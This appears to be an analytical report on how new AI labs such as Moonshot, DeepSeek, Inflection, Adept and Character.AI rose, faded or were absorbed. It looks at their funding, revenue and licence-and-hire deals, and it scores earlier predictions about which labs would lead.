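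Investors recognised this late. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026, according to figures from the research firm Rhodium Group reported in ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). At $4 billion, Moonshot was worth an eighth as much as Safe Superintelligence, which had released nothing. Chinese labs generally had lower valuations than American ones, so this does not mean that investors had ranked Moonshot below every neolab, but anyone who chose between labs by valuation would have missed Moonshot.

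As of December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best model with downloadable weights, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot may have fallen to sixth overall because of Google's new models, unless K3.1 Pro has restored its previous rank.

### What Chinese labs earn

DeepSeek and Moonshot reached the top five with far less revenue than the American leaders have now. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhang's Chinese summary of the report, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, gives annualized revenue for each company.

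| Company | Annualized AI revenue, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.AI | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The four independent startups among the Chinese firms together earn $4.6 billion, about 4% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. All these figures are rough estimates. Rhodium's estimate for DeepSeek is only half of Epoch's, and the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models, not everything they earn from AI.

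Low prices explain part of the gap. A subscription to Z.AI's chatbot costs about $12 a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus. About 6% of MiniMax's monthly app users paid in the first nine months of 2025, close to ChatGPT's 5%, so Chinese users were not noticeably less willing to pay.

Downloadable weights also let other companies sell the same model. In August 2026, Z.AI released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between suppliers. Within a day, 12 competitors were offering it too. After 20 days there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.AI, and Z.AI's share of the model's use had fallen from 88% to 22%. Total use grew by 17% in that time, so Z.AI's sales of the model fell by about 70%. According to Zhang, DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

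A model's popularity is a poor guide to its developer's income. In mid-July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026). That ranking also overstates their popularity, because most people who use Claude or ChatGPT don't go through OpenRouter.

Moonshot is trying to get a share of what others earn from its models. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a commercial agreement. Reuters reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. The licence may be hard to enforce because it is unclear whether copyright covers the numbers that make up a trained model.

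A lab can evidently enter the top five with about $1 billion of annualized revenue, the same as Anthropic had at the start of 2025. Staying there may be harder. Anthropic spent about ten times as much on compute in one quarter of 2026 as Moonshot earns in a year. Chinese labs have used investors' money to make up for lower revenue. Z.AI, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot and similar companies raised about ¥9 billion in 2025 and ¥179 billion (roughly $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), published before AI shares fell in the autumn, concludes that their expansion probably depends on the stock market.

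### Mistral, which lasted without leading

Mistral started in Paris in April 2023 with founders as well qualified as those of the labs that rose. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Meta's Llama models. They raised €105 million within weeks, and in February 2024 they released Mistral Large, which performed close to the leading models. Mistral may have ranked in the top five on Arena for a few weeks that spring, as Cohere probably did, but it was outside the top seven in September 2026. It rented its early compute and has since begun building its own data centres. It sells mainly to European companies and governments that want a supplier outside the United States and China. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion round in September 2025. Mistral has done well as a business, and its history up to early 2024 would be hard to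 distinguish from that of a lab that later became a major developer.

### Time and money before the first leading model

| Lab | Founded | First leading model | Time taken | Outside money raised by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | GPT-3, mid-2020 | 4½ years | About $1.1 billion |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | About 2 years | About $1 billion |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | 17 months | Over $6 billion |
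| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 months | None |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 40 months | Over $1 billion |

OpenAI's total includes all of Microsoft's $1 billion, which Microsoft paid over several years. xAI received most of its money only three months before Grok-2, so the model probably cost much less than the amount in the table.

The four labs that had a leader to catch up with took between 17 and 40 months to do so. Forecasters should therefore be slow to dismiss a lab that has no leading model after two years, since Moonshot had none at that point. The amounts of money involved are a worse guide to the future than these times, because costs have risen so much.

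### Which factors were there at the start

The table below covers roughly the first six months of each lab. Mistral is in the last column for comparison.

| Factor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders with experience of machine learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backers who would pay for research before any sales | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
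| Founder from a leading lab | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Very rich founder or parent company | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thousands of its own chips | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| $1 billion in hand | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Significant revenue | No | No | No | No | No | No |

If even one lab succeeded without a factor, that factor is not always necessary. None of the five labs needed early revenue or $1 billion in hand, although many neolabs now start with that much money.

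Three factors were each necessary for only some labs, if any. DeepSeek would probably have failed without its own chips, because it could not have legally bought the same ones after October 2022. xAI would have struggled to raise $6 billion so early without Musk. Anthropic probably needed a founder from a leading lab, because its first backers had little else to judge it by. Nobody can check these judgements about what would have happened otherwise.

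All five labs had machine learning experience and patient backers, and it is hard to imagine any of them succeeding without both. But neither helps predict which labs will become major developers, because almost every serious entrant, including Mistral, has both.

The table covers only labs that succeeded, so it can't show what predicts success. That requires comparing how common a trait is among successful labs with how common it is among failed ones. Counting Moonshot, four of the five labs (80%) had a founder with experience at a leading lab. If 40% of failed labs also had such a founder, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and having one would be a good sign. If 95% did, the ratio would be 0.84, and having one would be a slightly bad sign.

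A small group of successful labs will also share some traits by chance. If half of all labs have a trait that has no effect on success, five successful labs will all have it one time in 32. Someone who checks 40 such unrelated traits, such as the founders' ages, the city or the size of the first team, has a 72% chance of finding at least one that all five share.

People who study only successes can also mistake a result of success for its cause. Radical Ventures says the best outcome for a neolab is to follow "the Anthropic playbook", which it summarises as leaving an incumbent, raising tens of billions of dollars, and building products and research that support each other. Anthropic did all three, but it had raised only about $1 billion when it released Claude and raised the tens of billions later.

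## Histories of labs that faded or were absorbed

We have to compare the labs that rose with labs that started about equally well and did not in order to learn which early advantages mattered. Inflection AI, Adept and Character.AI had well-known founders, plenty of early money and their own models. All three stopped competing at the frontier between March and August 2024, when large companies hired their founders and licensed their technology. 01.AI, Aleph Alpha and H Company fell behind in other ways.

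### Inflection AI

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. The company raised $225 million that year and $1.3 billion in June 2023, when investors including Microsoft and Nvidia valued it at $4 billion.

Much of the money was for compute. Inflection planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. At $1.95 per chip per hour, the price Epoch AI assumes Anthropic paid in late 2024, renting the whole cluster would cost about $376 million a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, so Inflection was planning on a similar scale. Inflection trained its second model on about 5,000 of the chips and may never have had all 22,000 running.

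Inflection released its product, a free chatbot called Pi that was designed to be a sympathetic companion, in May 2023. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ranks Pi tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits in February 2024, far behind the ninth. Visits to Pi barely grew, while visits to many rivals grew quickly. The count excludes phone app users, but most of the competing developers the CMA questioned also knew little about Inflection. Pi's underlying model did about as well as many rivals' on standard benchmarks, so poor technology was probably not the main reason Pi had so few users.

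Inflection had little or no income either. Its plan to sell models to businesses was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers the CMA heard from saw any advantage in its offer over established ones. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions to Pi were unlikely to pay for new models, though Microsoft wanted the deal cleared and so had a reason to make Inflection look weak.

Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024. On 7 March, Inflection released Inflection-2.5 and announced that it nearly matched GPT-4. On 19 March, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several colleagues, and almost all of Inflection's 70 staff followed. While the founders were arranging to leave, a forecaster who relied on Inflection's announcements would have thought the company was catching up.

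Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $33 million for a promise not to sue over its hiring of Inflection's staff, according to Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*. Pay for those hires probably brought the total above $1 billion. Inflection promised its first investors $1.50 for every dollar they had invested and promised those who joined in 2023 $1.10.

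To keep these promises to every investor in cash, Inflection would have needed about $1.8 billion, which is $1.1 billion more than the fee it received from Microsoft. It can't have had the extra $1.1 billion left after two years of buying compute and paying staff, unless much of the 2023 round was unspent. More likely, Inflection did not repay some investors, such as Microsoft itself, in the same way, or part of the round had come as cloud credits.

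Suleyman still headed Microsoft AI in November 2026 (Landymore, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, 2026). He could not have built a frontier model in his first 20 months there because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing general AI on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). After the two companies renegotiated, Suleyman formed a team to build frontier models, with Simonyan as a senior member (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). In March 2026 he gave up responsibility for Microsoft's Copilot assistant to concentrate on that work, he and Nadella told staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*.

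Inflection carried on under a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to business customers. In August 2024 it limited how much free users could talk to Pi, to reduce the load on its chips.

### Adept

David Luan, a former head of engineering at OpenAI who had also worked at Google, started Adept in 2022 with several researchers from both companies. They included Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who soon left to found Essential AI. Adept wanted to build an early version of what people now call agents by training models to operate ordinary office software. It raised about $415 million, and investors valued it at over $1 billion.

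Nobody has published a good estimate of Adept's compute. The models it released openly in 2023 had about 8 billion parameters, which was small even then. In January 2024 it announced a larger model, Fuyu-Heavy, which Adept itself ranked third in the world among models that handle both text and images, behind OpenAI's and Google's.

Adept never turned this research into a successful commercial product, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024). In June 2024, Fortune (2024) covered reports that Adept was discussing a sale. Microsoft, one of the companies named, said it had no interest in buying. Later that month, Adept announced that Amazon was hiring its leaders. Adept said that building both its own general models and a product would have required it to devote a lot of attention to raising money.

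Amazon hired Luan, four other co-founders and about two-thirds of Adept's staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's models and data, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, from the newsletter The Batch. The companies did not disclose the price. Semafor reported that investors would roughly get their money back, so the fee and Adept's remaining cash probably totalled about $400 million.

Luan ran a new AI lab at Amazon until he announced in February 2026 that he was leaving. Kelsey Szot, another Adept co-founder, was still at Amazon then, and another former Adept employee was leading research on training Amazon's agent models, according to *Head of Amazon’s AGI lab is leaving in latest exit* (2026). The staff who had stayed at Adept were to build agent software under a new chief executive.

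### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after building a chatbot that Google was reluctant to release. Their company, Character.AI, let people create and talk to chatbots modelled on real or fictional characters. It trained its own models but raised only $193 million, including a 2023 round that valued it at $1 billion.

Unlike Inflection, Character.AI was popular. According to the CMA, it received 5% to 10% of British chatbot visits in January and February 2024, when Claude received less than 5%. But most of Character.AI's users paid nothing, and answering their messages used a lot of compute.

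In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that brought back both of Character.AI's founders. About 30 of the company's 130 staff went with them, and investors received $88 a share, roughly two and a half times the price in the last round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, also from The Batch. According to TipRanks's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars, and getting him back was Google's main aim. The deal cost more than $80 million for each person who moved, compared with roughly $9 million for each of Inflection's staff in that company's deal.

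Character.AI used the money from its $2.7bn Google deal to buy out its investors and gave ownership to the remaining employees (Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*). It stopped training models from scratch and switched to open ones such as Meta's Llama. Dominic Perella, its interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that frontier models had become too expensive even for a large startup.

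Families sued the remaining company and Google, alleging that Character.ai's chatbots had contributed to teenagers' self-harm and suicide, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, blaming legal, regulatory and operational difficulties (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026).

On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for its brand, apps and models in a bankruptcy auction. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash and covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in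 bankruptcy auction* (2026). State regulators are objecting, and the court has not yet held a hearing on the sale.

Together the bids come to about 2% of what Google paid in 2024. The lawsuits account for some of the fall, so the difference isn't an exact measure of what the founders were worth. But it fits the report that Google was mainly paying for people. De Freitas was still at Google DeepMind in January 2026. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June, less than two years after the deal.

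### 01.AI, Aleph Alpha and H Company

Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, founded 01.AI in 2023, and investors valued it at $1 billion within eight months. Its Yi-Lightning model ranked sixth on Arena in October 2024, which may have put the company among the top five developers for a few weeks. Lee said training the model cost about $3 million and used 2,000 chips. Three months later, he said that 01.AI would stop training the largest models because only big companies could afford them. Some of its staff moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. By March 2025, 01.AI was selling software that helped businesses use DeepSeek's models.

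Aleph Alpha, which Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded in Germany in 2019, built its own language models for governments and companies. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding, but only about €110 million of that was equity, and most of the rest was research funding and promised orders. In 2024 Andrulis said that having a European language model was not enough of a business, and the company moved towards software that works with other developers' models. He stepped down as chief executive in 2025. Aleph Alpha's shareholders are due to receive about 10% of the company formed by its merger with Cohere. At the $20 billion valuation given by Handelsblatt, that stake is worth $2 billion on paper, so Aleph Alpha's investors may do better than Inflection's, even though Aleph Alpha's models were never among the leaders.

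H Company, a Paris startup, began losing co-founders within months, and three of the five had left before it released anything. All three had come from DeepMind. According to Verdict, they are believed to have left because investors had too much control over the company. H had raised $220 million that May, so it was in no immediate danger of running out of money. It hired a new chief executive in 2025 and has released small open models, called Holo, that operate a computer through its screen. H is still in business but no longer tries to compete with the largest general-purpose models.

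### How a licence-and-hire deal works

In a licence-and-hire deal, also called a reverse acqui-hire, a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. The CMA's decision shows how Microsoft and Inflection did it:

1. The two companies agreed on terms.
2. Inflection and its shareholders gave up the right to sue Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft made no job offers until it had this agreement.
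3. Microsoft made separate offers to the staff. Those who accepted ended their contracts with Inflection and signed new ones.
4. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence, so the team could go on using its methods without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others.
5. Inflection used the money to repay investors and appointed a new chief executive. Microsoft increased its credit and lent back some engineers for a transition period.

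| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $1.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Hiring company | Microsoft, March 2024 | Amazon, June 2024 | Google, August 2024 |
| Reported price, without staff pay | $653 million | Not disclosed | $2.7 billion |
| Share of staff who moved | Almost all | About two-thirds | About a quarter |
| Investors' return | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money | Roughly their money back | About 2.5 times the last share price |

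Large companies had several reasons to prefer hiring a lab's team to buying the lab. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted people who already worked well together, not a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA concluded that hiring the team was worth more than hiring the same number of engineers separately, because the team brought its own projects and working habits.

The deals were also quick. American law requires advance notice of most large purchases of companies or their assets, but generally not of hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence. The Federal Trade Commission investigated whether Microsoft had used this gap to avoid a merger review and sent Amazon questions about Adept. In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office, US senators also urged regulators to investigate the Adept deal.

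British merger law can cover such deals. In September 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's model and chatbot development, even though it had bought no shares. It allowed the deal because Inflection was too weak for its loss to reduce competition much. By the time of the decision, the team had been working at Microsoft for almost six months.

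Large companies still make such deals. Nvidia, for example, hired the Essential AI team in June 2026. Radical Ventures treats absorption by a larger company, or a sale to a specialised buyer, as the standard outcome for neolabs. It warns that investors may get little from some of these deals and that the number of likely buyers is shrinking.

### Whether absorption counts as failure

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all failed the top-five test, because none had a model among the leaders when it stopped competing. Their founders did much better, as Suleyman runs AI at one of the world's largest companies and Shazeer became very rich. Most investors lost nothing, though a 10% gain is poor for a venture fund, which needs a few very large gains to offset its many losses.

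VCBench, the study of 9,000 founders, would count Inflection as a success because it raised more than $500 million. That dataset was built for investors, and a study of major developers could count the same company as a failure. Outcomes for employees can also differ from both measures. Those who took ownership of Character.AI in 2024 owned a company that was bankrupt two years later.

The base rate also depends on whether it counts labs that had already stopped trying to build frontier models. Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months after losing almost its whole team, and 01.AI joined the list a month after Lee gave up training the largest models. Excluding Inflection raises the original Seoul rate from one in five to one in four. Excluding both labs raises the rate for the longer list from one in eight to one in six.

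Even labs that are still trying may look less capable than they are if large companies often absorb them early. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance each year of entering the top five. Over three years, its chance of getting there is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Now suppose it also has a 20% chance each year of being absorbed first. Only 70% of such labs are still in the running after one year and 49% after two, so the chance becomes

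0.10 + 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.49 × 0.10 = 0.22

The success rate falls from 27% to 22%, even though the labs are equally good in both cases. The real effect depends on which labs accept offers. If only labs that would have failed anyway accept, absorption barely changes the rate.

### Inflection beside Anthropic

By June 2023, Inflection and Anthropic had each raised about $1.5 billion. Both had founders from leading labs and planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on compute. Nine months later, Inflection's team had left for Microsoft, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was at the top of Arena.

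Anthropic and Inflection already differed in June 2023. Claude ranked second on Arena, behind GPT-4, while Inflection's first model was well behind both. Anthropic also sold access to Claude so other companies could build products on it, whereas Inflection offered Pi for free and sold almost nothing. Anthropic was a year older, which may explain some of its lead, but Inflection still had no established business customers at the same age.

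Anthropic and Inflection also had different relationships with their backers. Google had invested in Anthropic and become its cloud supplier, and Amazon soon did the same. Microsoft had invested in Inflection but already backed OpenAI, so it had less reason to pay for another frontier model. Anthropic's founders, unlike Inflection's, had left their previous employer over safety and had structured the company so that they would keep control. A forecaster might have expected them to be less willing to join a large company, but could not have been sure.

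Web traffic would have been less helpful. The CMA puts both Pi and Claude below 5% of British visits in January and February 2024, and its published ranges are too broad to show how far ahead Claude was. Claude passed 5% only in March, the month Claude 3 came out.

We cannot determine from one pair which of these differences mattered, because every difference between the two companies fits the outcome equally well. We also chose the pair knowing what had happened to both companies. A forecaster in 2023 might have given as much weight to Inflection's much larger single round, which would have suggested the wrong outcome.

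### Adept beside MiniMax

MiniMax started in Shanghai within a few months of Adept and survived without becoming a leader. It is still independent and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but it was outside the top seven on the Intelligence Index that September. Its founder, Yan Junjie, came from the Chinese AI company SenseTime and was less well known to American investors than Luan.

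By early 2024, MiniMax had a popular app for talking to fictional characters, similar to Character.AI's. That March it raised about $600 million in a round led by Alibaba. Three months later Adept, which had no successful product, was reportedly discussing a sale.

MiniMax's sales cannot have paid for its models, since it took in about $30 million in 2024 and lost far more. But having users may have helped it persuade investors to pay for the next model, while Adept had decided not to spend its time on that kind of fundraising. MiniMax was also in China, so an American company would have found it hard to hire its whole team, and Alibaba was investing in several Chinese labs rather than absorbing them. MiniMax's founders might have accepted an offer like the one Amazon made to Adept if anyone had made one.

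### Compute, revenue and outside offers

A shortage of compute does not explain well why Inflection faded. It had about 5,000 H100s for a single training run in 2023, more than twice as many chips as DeepSeek reported using for V3 a year later. DeepSeek had better methods by then, but Inflection could have adopted them. When Suleyman left Inflection, he took a job where a contract limited the size of the models he could train, so access to more compute for frontier models can't have been his immediate reason for leaving.

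The cost of compute seems to explain the other cases better. Character.AI and 01.AI both stopped training large models, citing the cost, and Adept did not want to keep raising money to train them. But the people who gave these reasons were explaining a retreat, and may have preferred to cite cost rather than poor results. DeepSeek faced the same American chip restrictions as 01.AI and kept going with a hedge fund's money.

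The labs that gave up lacked a backer willing to pay for the next model without sales, or did not want to depend on one. Lack of revenue also fits Inflection and Adept, and Aleph Alpha changed direction to find a business that worked, but none of the five labs that rose had significant revenue in its first six months either. xAI and DeepSeek reached the top five before their sales could have paid for much, because Musk's investors and Liang's hedge fund covered the cost. Backing is a more specific explanation than revenue, but it is harder to observe in advance, since investors may not decide until a lab asks them.

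Good outside offers may explain why a lab ends in absorption instead of slow decline. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a lab that will be worth $100 billion if it becomes a major developer and nothing otherwise. The stake is worth more on average than a certain $300 million only if the chance of success is above 3%:

$300 million ÷ (10% × $100 billion) = 0.03

Most people prefer a certain fortune to a small chance of a much larger one, so a founder might accept a large offer to leave even if the lab has a 10% chance of success. Famous researchers are more likely to raise money for a lab but also more likely to receive such offers, so a founder's reputation can help a lab start and later make it more likely to lose that founder.

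To test this properly, we would need to know about founders who refused offers, and few refusals become public. According to Verdict, Meta tried to buy both Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines in 2025, and both turned it down. Neither has reached the top five so far, so refusing was not enough to get them there. A lab's difficulties can also begin before an offer arrives. Adept was reportedly in sale talks before Amazon hired its leaders, which suggests that it was already struggling when its founders chose to leave.

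## Earlier predictions about new labs and how they turned out

Predictions made beforehand are a better guide to how much people could have foreseen than explanations made afterward, because it is easy to explain why Anthropic became a major developer and Adept did not once the outcome is known. We can score a prediction only if it specifies what would prove it wrong and by what date, and several of the best-known predictions about AI labs leave out one or the other.

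### Three claims from 2023

In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained a document that Anthropic had prepared for investors. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), the company was raising $300 million and wanted up to $5 billion within two years, partly for a model ten times as powerful as any then available. It told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

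It is too early to judge this prediction, because only a company outside that group catching up after 2026 could prove it wrong. Anthropic also didn't define the group or say what counts as catching up. If it had meant a single winner, the prediction would already look wrong. *AI's endless game of thrones* (Axios, 2026) describes the lead passing from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic between autumn 2025 and the following spring, and FutureSearch puts the median lead at about seven weeks. But all three companies were already near the front, so a fairer test is whether any company outside the top five in late 2026 enters the top five over the next few years.

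Sam Altman made the second claim in Delhi in June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who had run Google's Indian business, asked whether three very good engineers with $10 million could build something substantial (Analytics Drift). Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that Indian startups should try anyway (DailyAI).

This answer to Anandan's question has held up. DeepSeek, the usual counterexample, claimed to have trained its model for only $6 million (Fortune, 2026), but that figure covers only one training run. The technology analyst Benedict Evans put the cost of building DeepSeek at around $1.6 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Mirendil's cheap coding model is closer to a real exception, but the company had already raised $200 million.

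If Altman meant that nobody could compete with OpenAI, he was wrong at the time, because Claude ranked second on Arena. In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, he said people may have taken the remark out of context, but that staying at the frontier was still expensive (Storyboard18).

The third claim went the other way. In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a memo inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Daniel (2023) named Sernau as its author in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*. Volunteers had started to improve LLaMA, a model that had leaked from Meta, for as little as $100, and Sernau thought they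 would soon outpace the large companies. The memo contains several separate predictions.

| Sernau's claim | What would prove it wrong | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People won't pay for closed models when free ones are comparable | Large sales of closed models while free ones are about as good | Probably wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic had $105 billion of annualized revenue by August, when free models were only months behind |
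| Giant models slow a company down | The leading labs gaining from much larger training runs | Wrong |
| Meta is the clear winner, because others build on its models | Developers building mainly on other companies' models | Wrong. The best downloadable models are now Chinese, and Meta keeps its own best models closed |
| Secrecy won't protect a lead, because researchers change jobs | One company staying far ahead for years | Right so far |
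| Open models will eventually overtake OpenAI | Nothing, since there is no date | Too vague to score |

Sernau's main mistake was to treat cheap changes to an existing model as evidence that building a new one had become cheap. The volunteers relied on a model that Meta had paid to train. Vicuna, one of Sernau's examples, cost $300 and was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

### Lists of finalists

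From late 2024, several investors named the companies they expected to lead. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2025* listed five "finalists", which Entrepreneur India's *2025 to Test AI Ideas for Viability* (2024) covered on 11 December 2024, about six weeks before DeepSeek released R1. In March 2025, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI told Bloomberg that he expected three developers to survive in China and perhaps four to lead in the United States (*AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout*, 2025). A few months later, the investor Elad Gil named seven core companies in *AI Market Clarity*. In January 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* compared the five companies that Sequoia had picked.

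| List | Companies | In Arena's top five, March 2026 | In the Intelligence Index's top five, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | 4 | 4 |
| Lee | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance | 5 | 3 |
| Gil | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Mistral | 4 | 4 |
| FutureSearch | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | 4 | 4 |

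These are good results, and Sequoia's may be perfect by December if Google's recovery has pushed Moonshot down to sixth. But the lists took little foresight. Sequoia named the companies that had already matched or nearly matched GPT-4, so it was mostly predicting that the leaders would stay ahead. The few new entrants are harder to predict, and Sequoia, Gil and FutureSearch all missed both Alibaba and Moonshot.

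By mid-2025 Sequoia had changed its mind. In *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, it described SSI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek as new competitors that relied more on talent than on compute. Of the three, only DeepSeek has reached the top five, and it had probably done so before Sequoia wrote this. Palazzolo, in *A New Wave of Foundation Model Developers Is Coming*, reports an earlier reversal among venture capitalists, who had said for months that it was too late to start a language-model company, then within weeks became more positive about startups with other kinds of models.

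Gil and Evans drew nearly opposite conclusions from the cost of AI. Gil thought few new core companies would start, because they would need so much capital. Many labs have started since, several with $1 billion or more, but none has become a leader, so Gil was right only if "core" means leading. According to Fortune, Evans thought anyone with enough capital could build a model to rival the best. Amazon and Microsoft have far more capital than any startup, yet neither was in the top seven on the September index. Some forecasts are too vague to score, such as Axios's warning in November 2025 that startups with famous founders "could hit a wall" and that larger companies could buy them.

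### Anthropic's rise

In January 2026, FutureSearch predicted that Anthropic would have the best AI, broadly defined, at the end of the year. In August it said, correctly, that it had predicted Anthropic's rise to top lab of the year. In an autumn comparison by FutureSearch, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 64.6 points, against 60.0 for Google's best model. Anthropic was still first at the start of December.

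But FutureSearch already considered Anthropic's models the best in January, so it was predicting that a leader would stay ahead. It gave no probability, so we can't judge how much credit the prediction deserves. The venture firm Madrona similarly wrote in *2026* that Anthropic could match or surpass its biggest competitor, though Madrona was discussing the company's value to investors.

FutureSearch ranked the five labs from 1 to 5 on models, data, compute, talent and the automation of research. Google had the best average rank, 2.0, ahead of Anthropic with 2.6 and OpenAI with 2.8, but FutureSearch chose Anthropic because it thought talent and automation mattered most.

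The compute ranking was probably wrong. FutureSearch put xAI second and Anthropic last, whereas Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 put Anthropic third and xAI last. With Epoch AI's order, the averages become

Anthropic: (1 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2.2

Google: (2 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 3) ÷ 5 = 2.2

OpenAI: (3 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 2) ÷ 5 = 2.2

The scores would then have produced a three-way tie. The correct prediction therefore depended on FutureSearch's judgement about which factors mattered, and one correct prediction is weak evidence that this judgement is reliable.

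Epoch AI extended the revenue trends of OpenAI and Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic would move ahead in August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027 (Epoch AI). The estimate was public by 20 February 2026 (gu-log, *Epoch Data*, 2026). Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second quarter, with sales of $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion, according to Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset*. This was within the interval and a few months earlier than the central estimate. Epoch AI had assumed that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.4-fold a year, but its sales rose only 18% that quarter, which would be about 1.9-fold over a year at the same pace (1.18⁴ ≈ 1.9).

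### The Manifold question

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Its question *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* opened around June 2024. The answer will be yes if a new lab's general-purpose model is first, tied for first or clearly second.

Ihor Kendiukhov, who runs the question, defined a new lab as any organisation except OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. A trader pointed out that Alibaba, Cohere, Zhipu and others were missing, but Kendiukhov added only Nvidia. Alibaba, founded in 1999, therefore counts as a new lab, and the question is about whether any organisation outside the list, old or new, can reach the top two.

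The probability on Manifold rose from 60% on 9 January 2025 to 75% on 22 February and 90% by 4 April. DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January probably explains the increase. One trader asked whether R1 already qualified, since it was first or second on several benchmarks. Kendiukhov called it a candidate but wanted to see how it did on Arena, in case DeepSeek had tuned it to the benchmarks.

The question was still open in April, so the price combined the chance that Kendiukhov would accept R1 with the chance that another model would qualify later. If r is the chance that R1 counts, and the January price of 60% still applied to later models, then

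price = r + (1 − r) × 0.60

A price of 90% implies that r was 0.75. So traders may have raised the price only because they expected R1 to count, without changing their minds about what other labs would achieve.

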